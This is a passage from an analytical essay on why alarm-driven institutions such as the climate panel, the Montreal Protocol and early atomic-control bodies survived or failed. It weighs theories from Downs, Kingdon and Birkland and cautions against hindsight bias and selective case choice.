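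An institution may need its first backer less as it gets older. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* presents evidence that an international organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leaves. But when the strongest country in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and the country often comes back after reforms. This is mildly encouraging for the climate panel and the climate convention now that the United States is leaving both. However, the pattern may partly reflect which organisations strong countries choose to leave, and few regional powers matter as much to an organisation as the United States does to these two.

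Hiroshima also provides the best evidence on foreign rivals. Congress could create a commission without asking anyone abroad, but international ownership needed the consent of Stalin, who wanted his own bomb. The climate convention counts against this explanation, because nearly every country joined even though each would gain if the others paid to cut emissions. They could join safely because the convention required so little. The absence of a rival is also not enough to produce an institution. Joining a panel on nuclear winter would not have required any government to give up a weapon, but no such panel appeared for four decades.

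### Costs that fell

The Montreal Protocol hastened the development of substitutes for CFCs, and companies resisted it much less once these were available. It is therefore the natural example of an institution that lasted because obeying it became cheaper. The National Institutes of Health reduced the cost of complying with its recombinant DNA guidelines more directly, by relaxing them.

The climate panel counts against this explanation. Its reports have become longer and its reviews more demanding, so they take more of the unpaid authors' time. Becoming easier to run can help an institution last, but it can't explain why anyone founded the institution, because it happens afterward.

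### Downs, Kingdon and Birkland

Lewis's figures contradict Downs's claim that agencies persist, if he meant the agencies themselves. The claim is closer to the truth for their functions, because the federal government usually moves an agency's work elsewhere when it closes the agency.

Kingdon's emphasis on ready proposals fits the climate panel's success. It also fits the failures over the freeze and nuclear winter, which Downs's theory does not explain. Lewis's evidence about changes of party is more useful than Kingdon's account for explaining what happens after an institution is founded.

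Birkland's claim that events speed up changes already under way holds up well, although the column for disasters appears to count against his account. Disasters have been especially effective at changing existing institutions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Three Mile Island and the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Fukushima.

### Does it help to start at the peak?

If Downs is right about the importance of public enthusiasm, institutions founded at the peak of an alarm should last longer than those founded later. The American atomic law and the nuclear industry's institute fit this, since each came within a year of the event that prompted it. But the plan for international atomic ownership also came within a year of Hiroshima, when public interest was very high, and it failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also a counterexample, since it opened twelve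 years after Hiroshima and is now 69 years old.

By the time the agency was founded, the American monopoly had ended, and the agency asked much less of governments than Baruch had. These differences seem more important than the new alarm set off by the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s. That alarm may be part of the explanation, but if we find a new peak for every late success, the theory can never be proved wrong.

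Starting an institution when public attention peaks therefore seems to help most when one legislature or industry can act alone, before opponents have organised. A treaty needs several governments to want compatible things at the same time, and public attention in one country cannot guarantee that.

### Do institutions last because they ask little?

The climate panel and the climate convention have both lasted, though neither can force a government to do anything. The Kyoto Protocol had binding limits and a penalty, and Canada left before the penalty could apply. Governments therefore seem willing to keep an institution only if it is too weak to constrain them.

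The American cases do not fit this pattern. The Atomic Energy Commission, the recombinant DNA guidelines and the nuclear industry's institute all had strong means of enforcing compliance, and their functions have all lasted. These institutions can be strict because the people they govern cannot easily leave. Strictness threatens an institution mainly when its members can leave easily, as governments usually can.

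The Montreal Protocol is both international and strict. A country that left it would lose trade, and the United States gained much more from the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals than it paid for them. Treaties do face a trade-off between being international and being strict, but governments can sometimes avoid it when the problem is cheap enough to solve.

The statistical evidence for the trade-off is weak. In one of Gray's three main models, organisations with more ambitious plans for economic integration were more likely to be dead, but this result does not appear in the other two. The direction of causation is also unclear. Governments that disagree tend to write weak agreements, and their disagreement may limit what an institution achieves, whatever the agreement says.

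Having no power to compel governments may stop protecting an institution once its work can affect their decisions. No government has to obey the climate panel, but governments have fought over its timetable because its reports could influence the next review of their climate pledges.

Being able to change its rules may help an institution handle the trade-off better than being weak does, though this is not one of the seven explanations. The NIH could loosen its rules, and members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten theirs, as the evidence and costs changed. The climate convention has been much harder to strengthen because changes require consensus.

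### How much of this is hindsight?

The column for powerful parties fits the outcomes best. Six of the seven institutions that lasted score "yes" and the other scores "partly", while all four failures score "no". We should be suspicious of this fit, because someone who knows that an institution survived can nearly always find a powerful party that wanted it.

Someone who knows the outcomes while filling in the table can make a worthless explanation look perfect. Suppose all seven explanations were worthless, and each was present in a random seven of the eleven settled cases. The chance that a particular explanation would exactly match the seven survivors is one in 330, and the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 2 per cent. If the person filling in the table knows the outcomes and can swap one debatable "yes" with one debatable "no" in each column, that second chance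 rises to about 47 per cent.

The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the outcome was known. For the climate panel, records show the bargaining among American agencies in 1986. For the nuclear industry, the companies already shared the risk of another accident in 1979, regardless of what later happened to their institute. The evidence about the climate convention is much more open to interpretation.

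The cases are also few and closely connected. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early history of atomic control is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend learning more from the many decisions within the episode than from how it ended. For the same reason, close comparisons, such as those between the two climate bodies or the two atomic plans of 1946, deserve more weight than the totals in each column.

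The choice of cases can also mislead. In the 1970s, Herbert Kaufman examined 421 American agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis points out that Kaufman's sample left out every agency that began and ended between those years. Any list of famous alarms similarly leaves out some short-lived institutions.

Another objection is that many of the results would have come without the institutions. Civilians might have run atomic energy under the War Department's bill, nuclear plants had commercial reasons to improve, and the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. These are good reasons to doubt how much the institutions achieved, but they do not explain why the institutions lasted. Survival is also poor evidence of merit, because James and colleagues found that the agencies British ministers set up as replacements performed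 no better than the ones they had closed.

The negative conclusions withstand these objections best, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is always necessary. A lasting institution does not need a disaster, a lever or a founding at the peak of public attention. The importance of a powerful party is less certain, but the comparison of the two climate bodies supports it, as does Lewis's finding that agencies are in more danger when the other party takes the presidency. The case for a ready plan is weaker, since three of the seven survivors had only part of one. The case for falling costs rests mostly on the Montreal Protocol.
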